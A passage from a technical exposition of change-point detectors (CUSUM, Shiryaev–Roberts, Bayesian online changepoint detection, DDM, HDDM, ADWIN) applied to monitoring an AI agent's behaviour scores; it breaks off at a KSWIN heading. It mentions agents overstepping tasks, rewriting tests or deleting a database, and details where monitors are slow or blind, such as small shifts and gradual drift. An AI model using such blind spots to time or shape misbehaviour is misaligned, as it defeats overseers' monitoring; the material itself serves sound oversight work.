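Exact values require solving an integral equation numerically. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, documents a function in the programming language R that does this, and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses it to obtain the same ARL of 465 and delay of 10.4 steps that JMP's guide lists. That ARL is half of Siegmund's because the detector is *two-sided*: it runs one CUSUM for rises and another for falls, so it has twice as many chances of a false alarm. The corresponding one-sided ARL is 931, within 1% of Siegmund's approximation. The running example needs only one side because a higher score always means more straying. A one-sided detector almost never detects changes in the other direction. For a design whose ARL is 200, Bourazas calculates that a fall of a quarter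 of a standard deviation would lengthen the average wait for an alarm to 970 steps.

Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked Siegmund's formula against 10,000 simulated sequences per setting. They conclude that the formula errs by at most 2%, but their results support this only for small shifts. For a shift of 3.5 standard deviations, the formula gives a delay of 1.50 steps and the simulations give about 1.73, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

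A more serious weakness is that the figures depend on the baseline being right. In an example from Bourazas, when the scores become twice as spread out but their mean stays the same, the average time to an alarm drops from 200 steps to about 15. An agent whose scores have become more erratic may deserve attention, but an operator who reads the alarm as a rise in the average score would be mistaken.

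Starting $S$ above zero shortens the delay in detecting a change that is present from the first step. With a *head start* of $h/2$, the delay in the example falls from 10.4 steps to 6.35, while the two-sided ARL drops only from 465 to 430. If nothing is wrong, the total soon falls back to zero and the head start has no further effect. A head start would suit an agent that takes over a task from another whose behaviour had drifted, or one that an operator has just restarted after a repair that may not have worked.

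### Why delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL

Lorden's proof that CUSUM is close to optimal also shows why avoiding false alarms adds so little delay. The proof treats CUSUM as a series of separate tests, with a new one starting at every step. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting step, with no floor, and stops only if its total reaches $h$. CUSUM raises its alarm as soon as any of these tests stops.

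At the baseline, the likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ of a single score has a mean of exactly 1, because

$$\int f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx = \int f_1(x)\,dx = 1.$$

The product of the ratios of several independent scores therefore also has a mean of 1. Because this product is never negative and keeps a mean of 1, the probability that it ever reaches $e^h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. At $h = 5$, each test has at most a 1 in 148 chance of ever stopping on a healthy stream. Lorden showed that if every test meets this limit, the ARL of the combined detector is at least $e^h$.

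After a departure, the test that started at the change point gains $D(f_1 \| f_0)$ per step on average, so it stops after roughly $h / D(f_1 \| f_0)$ steps. CUSUM cannot be slower than this test, whatever happened before the change. Each extra unit of threshold therefore multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 but adds only $1/D(f_1 \| f_0)$ steps of delay, which is two steps in the running example. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the same growth rates, and the thresholds Bourazas lists for $k = 0.5$ fit them well. For example, raising the ARL from 100 to 1,000 requires increasing $h$ from 2.85 to 5.07, which adds about 4.4 steps of delay.

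Setting $h = \log(\text{ARL})$ gives a delay of about $\log(\text{ARL})/D(f_1 \| f_0)$, which is Lorden's lower limit given earlier. At ordinary settings, though, this choice of $h$ is conservative. Setting $h = 5$ guarantees an ARL of at least 148, but the actual ARL is about 938. It is higher because tests that start at neighbouring steps share most of their scores, so their false stops cluster and many don't produce separate alarms. An operator who wanted an ARL of 938 and relied on the guarantee would choose $h = 6.84$. By Siegmund's formula, that detector would have an ARL of about 6,000 and a delay of 14 steps, nearly four more than necessary.

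### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

In symbols, Lorden sought the stopping time $T$ that minimises the worst-case delay

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid x_1, \dots, x_{\nu-1}\big]$$

among all detectors whose ARL is at least a given value. The supremum covers every change point $\nu$, the essential supremum covers every history before it (ignoring those with probability zero), and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. For CUSUM, the worst history is any that leaves $S$ at zero. Since $S$ also starts at zero, the delay for a change at the very first score is the worst case, and one calculation covers all the others.

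Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. Baron and Malov mention a later proof by Ya'acov Ritov that CUSUM is also the best Bayesian detector for a particular prior, which changes as the data arrive and is the least favourable to the detector. CUSUM can therefore be understood as the best defence against an opponent who watches the scores and picks the worst moment for the change.

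That may be too pessimistic for an agent whose package server fails at a random time, but it makes more sense for an agent that could choose when to misbehave. The proofs also assume that the scores are independent and that the operator knows both distributions.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

Operators rarely know how large a shift will be. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests designing for the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. CUSUM is optimal only for a shift of exactly the size the operator picks.

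The table uses Siegmund's formula to show how much worse a CUSUM performs when it is designed for the wrong size of shift. It compares the running example's detector, designed for a shift of 1, with CUSUMs designed for the shifts that actually occur. All the detectors have an ARL of 938.

| Actual shift, in standard deviations | Delay with $k = 0.5$ | Delay with the right $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 142 | 82 |
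| 0.5 | 38 | 31 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The penalty is modest for shifts of between half and twice the assumed size. It is severe for shifts smaller than $k$, because the total still tends to fall after the change and triggers the alarm only if enough high scores happen to accumulate. For these small shifts, the delay grows exponentially with the threshold. Raising $h$ from 5 to 7 adds four steps to the delay for a shift of 1, but increases it from 142 steps to 434 for a shift of 0.25.

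A limit on single scores, as in a Shewhart chart, detects very large shifts faster than CUSUM does. For a shift of three standard deviations, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average detection time of 2.0 steps for the Shewhart chart and 2.6 for CUSUM. Practitioners therefore often run both together.

The *generalized likelihood ratio* (GLR) avoids choosing a shift in advance by maximising over the size of the shift as well as its starting step. For a normal mean, the best-fitting shift for a given start is simply the average score since then, and the statistic becomes

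$$G_t = \max_{1 \le j \le t} \frac{\left(\sum_{i=j}^{t} x_i\right)^2}{2\,(t-j+1)}.$$

In this form, the GLR detects both rises and falls. A one-sided version considers only starting steps since which the average score is positive.

This flexibility makes it harder to tell excursions from departures. The four scores of 1.5 give $G = 6^2/8 = 4.5$, more than CUSUM's 4, because the GLR fits a shift of 1.5 where CUSUM assumes a shift of 1. $G$ then falls more slowly. After eight average healthy steps, $S$ is back at zero but $G$ is still 1.5. The GLR also needs a higher threshold for the same ARL, since it can fit chance patterns with a shift of any size.

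The GLR has no simple recursion, because a new score can change which starting step is best. By step 2,000, a monitor would have to compare 2,000 candidates. *Window-limited* versions consider only recent starting steps, which keeps the computation per step constant. Xie and colleagues report that these can remain asymptotically optimal if the window is long enough for the chosen false-alarm rate. At an ARL of 938, the leading term of the delay suggests a window of at least 14 scores for a shift of 1 and about 220 for a shift of 0.25, so a short window rules out detecting small shifts.

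Another option is to average the likelihood ratio over the possible shifts, weighted by how plausible each is. This *mixture* method generally has no recursion either. A simpler option is to consider only a few sizes of shift, such as 0.5, 1 and 2, and run one CUSUM for each. Three detectors raise at most three times as many false alarms as one. Tripling the ARL of each compensates for that, but delays detection of a shift of 1 by about two steps.

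### EWMA and Shiryaev–Roberts

The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) keeps a smoothed score in place of a total:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score, and each older score counts for less. The EWMA raises an alarm when $z_t$ moves too far from the baseline mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a two-sided EWMA with $\lambda = 0.2$ to the two-sided CUSUM of the running example, both with an ARL of 465. For a shift of 1, the delay is 10.36 steps for the EWMA and 10.38 for CUSUM. The EWMA is slightly slower for a shift of 0.5, at 40 steps to CUSUM's 38, and slightly faster for a shift of 2. These differences are so small that they give little reason to prefer either method.

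The EWMA responds to the excursion much as CUSUM does. Starting from zero, $z$ rises to 0.89, about 90% of its limit of 0.98, then shrinks by a fifth with each average healthy step. Because $z$ has no floor at zero, unusually good scores just before a departure can pull it below the baseline mean and delay the alarm, though their influence soon fades. A larger $\lambda$ gives recent scores more weight, so the EWMA detects large shifts sooner but small ones later.

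The *Shiryaev–Roberts* detector uses the same likelihood ratios as CUSUM, but it adds up the evidence for all possible change points, where CUSUM takes only the largest. It too has a recursion:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\, e^{\ell(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

Because the likelihood ratio averages 1 at the baseline, $R$ grows by an average of exactly 1 per healthy step. The average value of $R$ at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of steps until that alarm. With a threshold of 938, $R$ must be at least 938 when the alarm comes, so the ARL is at least 938.

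The excursion raises $R$ from zero to about 85, or 4.4 on a logarithmic scale, where the threshold is 6.8. A CUSUM with the equivalent guarantee would reach 4 against the same threshold, so adding up the evidence does not make the detector any better at ignoring excursions.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts depends on which delay matters. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's measure of worst-case delay, while Shiryaev–Roberts minimises the average delay for a change that comes long after the detector starts running. The second measure suits a monitor that runs for months and restarts after each false alarm. The two detectors' delays have the same leading term, so they differ little when false alarms are rare.

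Shiryaev–Roberts also links CUSUM to the Bayesian approach. If the change has a fixed probability $\rho$ of occurring at each step, Shiryaev's Bayesian detector follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with an extra factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives Shiryaev–Roberts, which therefore needs no assumption about how soon the change is likely to occur.

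## How Bayesian detectors estimate the time since the last change

CUSUM measures an amount of evidence, while a Bayesian detector computes a probability, which requires a further assumption about how often changes happen. Shiryaev's detector assumes a fixed probability of a change at each step, called the *hazard* ($H$). With $H = 0.01$, the average wait for a change is 100 steps.

### Shiryaev's rule for a single change

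Let $O_t$ be the odds that the change has happened by step $t$, meaning the probability that it has, divided by the probability that it hasn't. Each new score updates the odds:

$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1} + H}{1 - H}\; e^{\ell(x_t)}, \qquad O_0 = 0.$$

The fraction allows for a change at this step, and the likelihood ratio $e^{\ell(x_t)}$ accounts for the new score. The probability of a change is $O_t/(1+O_t)$, and the detector raises an alarm when this probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. The running example gives these probabilities when $H = 0.01$, each score after the excursion equals the baseline mean of 0, and each score during the departure equals the departure's mean of 1.

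| Steps since the scores moved | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excursion | 9% | 47% | 25% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Departure | 4% | 14% | 34% | 59% | 80% | 92% |

The excursion peaks at 47% and falls to 18% after three healthy steps. The departure passes 50% at step 8 and 90% at step 12. These figures are for a detector that has only just started. After a long stretch of average healthy scores, the odds settle at about 0.016, and the same excursion peaks at 64%.

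The probability falls after an excursion because Shiryaev's model does not allow scores to return to the baseline. Healthy scores can therefore only count as evidence that the change never happened and that the four high scores were chance. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) uses this single-change model as a building block for one in which the process can recover.

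*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) credits Shiryaev with proving, in work published between 1961 and 1978, that if the single-change model is right, a threshold on this probability gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm. According to Halme and Koivunen, the rule is also optimal, under some conditions, when the penalty for a premature alarm depends on how premature it is. Such a penalty may suit an operator who would not much mind replacing an agent shortly before it went wrong.

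### The run-length distribution

A stream with excursions has many change points, and the operator rarely knows the distribution after each one. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, handle both problems by tracking the *run length* $r_t$, the time since the most recent change point. Their model assumes that the scores between change points are independent draws from one distribution, whose parameters are drawn anew after each change. The detector keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates these probabilities after each score.

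1. For each run length $r$, it calculates $\pi_r(x_t)$, the probability density of the new score given only the last $r$ scores. This is the *predictive distribution*.
2. If the segment continues, the run length grows by one. The *growth term* is
$$P(r_t = r+1,\ x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\ x_{1:t-1})\ \pi_r(x_t)\,(1-H).$$
3. If the segment ends, the run length drops to zero. That can happen from any run length, so the *change-point term* is a sum:
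$$P(r_t = 0,\ x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\ x_{1:t-1})\ \pi_r(x_t)\,H.$$
4. Dividing every term by their total turns them into probabilities.
5. It adds the new score to the summary of each segment, ready for the next step.

Suppose scores within a segment are normal with standard deviation 1, and each new segment draws its mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After $n$ scores averaging $\bar{x}$, the predictive distribution for the next score is normal with mean $n\bar{x}/(n+1)$ and variance $1 + 1/(n+1)$. The variance is 2 before the segment has any scores and shrinks towards 1 as the estimate of the segment's mean improves. For yes-or-no scores with a uniform prior, the predicted chance of a violation after $k$ violations in $n$ episodes is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

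Only this predictive part depends on the kind of data. Adams and MacKay used the same algorithm to find changes in the mean of measurements from a drilled well, the variance of daily stock returns and the rate of coal-mining disasters. An operator could use the variance version to look for an agent whose scores have become more erratic without rising.

Under a constant hazard $H$, the probability that $r_t = 0$ is useless as an alarm signal because it always equals $H$, whatever the scores. This is because every term in the sum for $r_t = 0$ has a matching growth term in the same proportion. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points this out and notes that a change first shows one step later, at run length 1. The implementation it examined capped the number of run lengths at 500. Beyond that cap, the probability that $r_t = 0$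 varied, averaging 0.011 but at times reaching 1.

### Keeping the cost down

The number of possible run lengths grows by one per step, so the work per step grows too. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the run-length distribution when its total probability falls below a small value such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on the expected run length rather than on how long the stream has been running, although the worst case still grows.

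Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently reached essentially the same recursion in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*. Their detector tracks the time of the last change point, which carries the same information as the run length. To limit computation, they keep every candidate whose probability exceeds a cut-off and choose at random among the rest, giving each one chosen a probability equal to the cut-off. At any one step, this introduces an error no larger than the cut-off into the cumulative distribution. They also show how to recover the positions of all earlier change points from stored results, so an operator could later work out when an excursion began and ended.

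### Two change points for one excursion

To compare this method with Shiryaev's rule, suppose the baseline is already known and later segments draw their means as described above, with $H = 0.01$. The excursion in the running example raises the probability of a change to only 21%, compared with 47% under Shiryaev's rule, and three healthy steps reduce it to 8%. During the departure, the probability passes 50% at step 11 and 90% at step 16, three and four steps later than under Shiryaev's rule. It rises more slowly because this method does not know the size of the shift. A score of 1.5 is 2.7 times as probable under the known departure as at the baseline, but only 1.24 times as probable under a new segment whose mean could take any plausible value.

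So the example's excursion is too small for the method to treat as a change. If its four scores are 3 instead of 1.5, the probability that the baseline segment has ended exceeds 99.9% by the fourth score. When the scores drop back to 0, the detector has to find a second change point. The probability that a new segment has begun since the recovery is 8% after one healthy score, 31% after two, 59% after three and 77% after four.

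The run-length distribution does not show that the second change point is a return to the baseline. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) explains that the method retains only the most recent change point and so discards which state the process is in. After the return, it relearns the baseline mean from scratch. It also cannot easily resume the original segment, because at the excursion's peak the probability that this segment never ended is about 0.0001, roughly the level at which Adams and MacKay's pruning would delete that possibility.

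### From run lengths to an alarm

The original method has no rule for raising an alarm. Alami, Maillard and Feraud (2020) remark in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* that, despite its name, it "performs no detection at all". One could raise an alarm whenever the most probable run length drops sharply, but that rule would raise one alarm when an agent departs from its usual behaviour and another when it returns.

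An alarm for lasting departures has to ask two further things of the current segment: that it has already lasted a while, and that its mean lies outside the range an operator would accept. With a minimum length $m$ and an upper limit $c$ on the mean $\mu$ of the current segment, the detector would raise an alarm when

$$\sum_{r \ge m} P(r_t = r \mid x_{1:t})\; P(\mu > c \mid \text{the last } r \text{ scores})$$

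reaches a threshold such as 90%. Both factors are by-products of the recursion.

With $m = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, this probability peaks at 18% for the larger excursion, at the eighth step, and then declines. For the departure, it passes 90% at step 19. The probability that anything has changed would have reached 90% three steps earlier, at step 16, but a rule based on it would also have stopped the agent that recovered. An excursion lasting longer than $m$ steps could still trigger the slower rule.

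The limit $c$ must be defined relative to a fixed baseline. If the monitor compared each segment only with the previous one, the return from an excursion would look as abnormal as its start, and a departure would stop looking abnormal once it had lasted long enough to become the norm.

### Sensitivity to the hazard and the likelihood

The reported probabilities depend heavily on the hazard $H$. In the running example, the probability of a change under Shiryaev's rule peaks during the excursion at 8% with $H = 0.001$, 47% with $H = 0.01$ and 92% with $H = 0.1$. For the departure, it passes 90% at step 17, 12 or 7 respectively. An operator who guessed $H$ and trusted the probabilities could therefore get almost any balance between false alarms and delay.

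Adjusting the threshold removes most of this sensitivity. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, where all the detectors had the same ARL, Shiryaev's rule performed much like Shiryaev–Roberts whether its hazard was 1/1,000 or 1/50. It is safer to treat the probability as a statistic that needs calibrating than as the true chance that the agent has changed.

With multiple change points, the hazard $H$ covers the starts of excursions and the returns from them as well as the starts of departures. For agents that often stray and recover, $H$ should therefore be well above the rate at which departures begin. A constant hazard also implies that a segment is equally likely to end at each step, however long it has lasted. Adams and MacKay let $H$ vary with the run length, which could express the expectation that a deviation will end within a step or two if it ends at all. But the same function would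 apply to healthy segments, because the method does not distinguish them from deviations.

The assumed distribution of the scores matters at least as much. A single baseline score of 5 is 366 times as probable under a new segment as under the standard normal baseline, because the new segment's predictive distribution is wider. With $H = 0.01$, that one score raises the probability of a change to 79%. If a healthy agent occasionally gets such scores, for example because a judge misreads a reply, the detector will keep finding changes that did not happen. Dependence between scores can also cause false detections, because a cluster of similar scores looks like a short segment.

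Widening the standard deviation of the prior for a new segment's mean from 1 to 10 spreads the probability over shifts that will never occur. The evidence from the excursion's four scores then drops from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4, and the detector becomes slower to respond to every moderate shift.

### A version that resists outliers

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, changed how each segment learns its parameters. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each observation, and an extreme observation can shift the result without limit. Their version replaces the likelihood with a different measure of fit:

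$$\text{posterior}(\theta) \propto \text{prior}(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\omega \sum_i d_m(\theta, x_i)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the segment's parameters and $\omega$ sets how fast the detector learns. The loss $d_m$ compares the slope of the model's log-density with that of the data, and gives less weight to observations far from the bulk. Altamirano and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of models, this limits how much contamination at any one value can change the posterior. For many common distributions the updates remain simple algebra, so the method needs a similar amount of computation to the original. An earlier robust version, which relied on approximations, took about ten times as long on the well-drilling data.

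The robust version was compared with the standard method on simulated streams of 600 observations with six change points and 2% outliers, and the test was repeated ten times. On average, 91% of the change points the robust version reported were real, compared with 60% for the standard method. The robust version found 88% of the true change points and the standard method found 83%, but this difference is small compared with the variation between repeats.

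Altamirano and colleagues measure delay as the distance between a reported change point and the true one, which was 1.6 observations for the robust version and 1.1 for the standard one. They conclude that the robustness causes no delay, but this distance does not directly measure how long a detector takes to report a change. A detector could place a change point accurately and still report it many observations later. They also set one constant in the weighting using the complete data set, which a live monitor could not do, although they found that the results depended little on it.

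One test used a temporary drop in the Dow Jones index. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the index fell 150 points within seconds before recovering. The standard method marked change points that day, but the robust version marked none. Both methods found the lasting change in data from late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and prices stayed down.

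The robust version ignores that excursion because its values were extreme, not because it was brief. Down-weighting outliers would not help with an agent that strays mildly for ten steps, because such an agent produces none. A robust detector could also make the more dangerous error of ignoring a single extreme score from the step at which an agent deletes a database. An operator would need a separate limit on single scores to catch it.

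### What is proved about false alarms and delay

CUSUM's guarantees do not carry over to the run-length method. When Alami and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody had derived the method's false-alarm rate or detection delay. The change-point term makes this difficult because the weight of a new segment is a sum over every possible way of dividing the earlier data into segments, and the number of divisions grows rapidly with the length of the stream.

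Their *restarted* detector, for yes-or-no data, avoids this sum. Let $r$ now be the time of the last restart. Each later candidate $s$ starts with a weight based only on the possibility that nothing changed between $r$ and $s$. The detector multiplies this weight by a small number $\eta$, which replaces the hazard. As soon as any later candidate outweighs the one that started at $r$, the detector declares a change, deletes all its candidates and restarts.

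Alami and colleagues prove two things. If $\eta$ is small enough, the probability of *any* false alarm before the change is at most a chosen $\delta$. And if there are enough observations before the change, the delay is at most roughly

$$\frac{-\log \eta}{2\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the rate of positive results. The best possible delay has the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the denominator in place of $2\Delta^2$. For a rate of violations that rises from 5% to 20%, the divergence is 0.14 and $2\Delta^2$ is 0.045, so the proof allows about three times the delay that theory requires.

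A smaller $\eta$ also strengthens the guarantee against false alarms but weakens the guarantee on delay. Alami and colleagues recommend $\eta \approx 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations since the restart, and use this value in their simulations. But their condition for controlling false alarms always requires a smaller value. For $\delta = 5\%$ and $n = 100$, $\eta$ must be below about $10^{-7}$, whereas the recommended value is 0.01. In the example of the violation rate, using the smaller value raises the bound on the delay from about 100 episodes to about 360. The simulations are encouraging, with delays slightly shorter than those of the original method and of an improved GLR, but the false-alarm theorem does not cover the value of $\eta$ they use.

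*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) later extended the detector to data with more than two categories, again with near-optimal guarantees. This version would cover a record of which tool an agent calls at each step. Continuous scores, such as judge ratings, would need their own proof or conversion to yes-or-no values. Neither paper's proof addresses excursions. The restarted detector declares one change when the scores leave the baseline and another when they return.

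### A use in robot control

A robot's controller must also choose between ignoring a disturbance and adapting to it. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that updates its model of a robot's movements while the robot operates. At each step, every hypothesis about the past splits in two, one in which the dynamics have just changed and one in which they have not. The controller keeps the few hypotheses that best explain the data and averages their predictions. Unlike the run-length method, it keeps whole sequences of change points. After a suspected change, the controller keeps its old estimates but treats them as less certain, so that new data can move them faster.

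Yadav and colleagues tested the change-point mechanism on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with disturbances at known times. The total prediction error was 5.8 with the mechanism and 10.3 without it. They also flew a real four-rotor drone that carried a swinging weight and dropped it in mid-flight. The mechanism reduced the drone's tracking error by 11% to 18%, depending on the weight and the speed. Yadav and colleagues argue, plausibly, that weighing hypotheses makes the controller cautious about transient noise. The disturbances on the cart included both a brief push and lasting cuts in mass, but the reported error does not measure how well the controller told them apart.

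Adapting is the right response for a drone that has dropped its load, because it now has less weight to carry. A monitor built the same way would adjust to an agent that had started rewriting tests, and its prediction errors would shrink as the rewriting continued.

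## Concept-drift detectors from machine learning

Most change detectors in machine learning are designed to help a model adapt. For example, a model that predicts electricity prices gets worse as the market changes, and a detector signals when to retrain it. Researchers call such a change *concept drift*. Free software libraries include the best-known detectors with ready-made settings, so these detectors are an obvious first choice for monitoring an agent.

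### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer

Let $x$ be the input to a model and $y$ the right answer. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of the two, which has two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

*Virtual drift* is a change in $P(x)$ alone. The model receives different inputs, but the right answer for each input stays the same. This happens when a weather model trained in autumn is used in winter. *Real drift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input now has a different right answer. For a model that diagnoses illnesses from symptoms, a new strain causes real drift.

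The two call for different responses. In experiments by Oda (2026), in *What Changed*, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on a stream where the rule linking inputs to answers had changed. On a stream where only the inputs had changed, it used up 2,000 labelled examples and gained 0.2 percentage points. (A *label* is the right answer for one input, supplied by a person or by later events.)

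No detector can observe $P(y \mid x)$ directly. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, describe the model as a measuring instrument, and most detectors monitor how often it is wrong. They score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct, so every score needs a label. The error rate can also rise under virtual drift, because the model may do badly on unfamiliar inputs, and the detector cannot tell which kind of drift caused the rise.

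Detectors that compare inputs need no labels, but they miss changes that affect only which label is correct. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested one such detector, ABCD(X), by adding artificial drifts to real data. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. ABCD(X) scored 0.98 when they abruptly shuffled the input features and 0 when they changed the labels of one class.

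For an agent, $x$ can be the task and $y$ the score for how the agent handles it. In the earlier example, a new mix of tasks raised the rate of overstepping from 17% to 26%. That is virtual drift, because the agent treats each kind of task as before. If the agent starts to overstep on tasks it used to handle properly, that is real drift.

### Page–Hinkley

Page–Hinkley is CUSUM with a baseline that it estimates as it goes. It adds up how far each score exceeds the average so far, less an allowance $k$:

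$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x}_i - k),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of the first $i$ scores. It raises an alarm when $m_t$ has climbed by $h$ above its lowest value so far. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as CUSUM's floor at zero, so if $\bar{x}_i$ were replaced by the known baseline mean, the two detectors would be identical.

The running average means the operator doesn't need to know the baseline, but it absorbs part of any departure. With the running example's settings, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a departure that follows 100 average healthy scores triggers an alarm after 12 steps, compared with 10 for CUSUM. If only ten healthy scores come first, the total peaks at 1.7 and then falls, because by the tenth step of the departure the average has risen halfway to the new level. A Page–Hinkley monitor that starts shortly before an agent goes wrong may therefore never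 raise an alarm.

The operator still has to choose $h$. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this reliance on manual tuning as the method's main weakness.

### DDM and EDDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After $i$ examples it calculates the error rate $p_i$ and its standard deviation

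$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

While nothing changes, the error rate of a learning model should fall or stay level. DDM therefore remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, and compares the current values with them at two levels:

$$\text{warning:}\quad p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{drift:}\quad p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}.$$

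DDM starts storing examples when the error rate reaches the warning level. If the rate then reaches the drift level, DDM retrains the model on only the stored examples. If the rate falls back below the warning level first, Gama and colleagues treat the warning as a false alarm and keep the old model.

DDM has two weaknesses that matter for monitoring. The first is that $p_i$ averages over everything since the last reset, so a long healthy history dilutes a change, which CUSUM's floor prevents. If an agent's failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, DDM reaches the drift level after about 53 episodes when 200 healthy episodes came first, but after about 143 when 2,000 did.

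DDM's other weakness is that a lucky start can cause a false alarm. It usually starts checking after 30 examples, and an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of getting through its first 30 episodes without a failure. If that happens, $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ are both zero, and DDM treats the next failure as drift. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a larger number would not help, because it multiplies $s_{\min}$, which is zero.

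A variant called EDDM monitors the distance between errors, counted in examples, which should make it better at catching gradual change. It calculates the average distance plus two standard deviations and declares drift when this falls below 90% of its highest value so far. EDDM is sensitive to noise, as Khan and Sadaoui note. At a steady 10% failure rate, the distances average 10 episodes with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Even after 100 failures, the average is uncertain by nearly 10%, so a fall of that size can easily happen by chance.

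### HDDM

Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2014), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, removed the assumption that error rates are roughly normal. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent values between 0 and 1 and limits the probability that their average strays far from its expected value. If the mean has not risen, the average of $n_1$ recent scores exceeds that of $n_0$ older ones by

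$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

or more with probability at most $\alpha$. HDDM raises an alarm when the difference reaches $\varepsilon$.

One version, HDDM_A, uses plain averages and suits abrupt changes, while the other, HDDM_W, gives recent scores more weight and suits gradual ones. In the Python library scikit-multiflow, HDDM_W has a default $\alpha$ of 0.001 for drift and 0.005 for a warning. It also uses a two-sided test by default, as does HDDM_A in a newer library, CapyMOA. An agent's recovery may therefore trigger a second alarm unless the operator switches to the one-sided test.

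### ADWIN

HDDM compares the scores on either side of a single cut point. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, considers every possible cut. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast changes happen. It keeps a window $W$ of recent scores, which grows while nothing changes. After each new score, it looks for a way to divide the window into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than

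$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}.$$

Here $|W|$ is the number of scores in the window, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are how many fall in each of its two parts. If ADWIN finds such a cut, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The constant $\delta$ in ADWIN is a probability, not the size of a shift.

Take two parts of 100 scores each and $\delta = 0.002$, a common setting. Then $m = 50$ and $|W| = 200$, which gives

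$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{800}{0.002}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.9}{100}} \approx 0.36.$$

An agent that used to fail 10% of its episodes would have to fail 46% of the last hundred before ADWIN raised an alarm. With the same two samples and $\alpha = 0.001$, HDDM requires a difference of 0.26. ADWIN's requirement is stricter mainly because it tests many cuts, and each could produce a false alarm. (Khan and Sadaoui describe $m$ in ADWIN's formula as the harmonic mean of the two lengths. The harmonic mean is 100, twice the correct $m$, and using it would wrongly give a required difference of 0.25.)

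Smaller changes take much more data to detect. To detect a rise in violations from 5% to 20%, ADWIN needs about 660 episodes on each side of the change, or about 390 after the change if it already has 10,000 from before. Many implementations use a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the scores, which helps most when failures are rare.

The constant $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. When $\delta = 0.002$, this limit alone guarantees an ARL of only about 250 steps, but the actual ARL on independent scores is usually far longer because Hoeffding's bound is loose.

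### KSWIN

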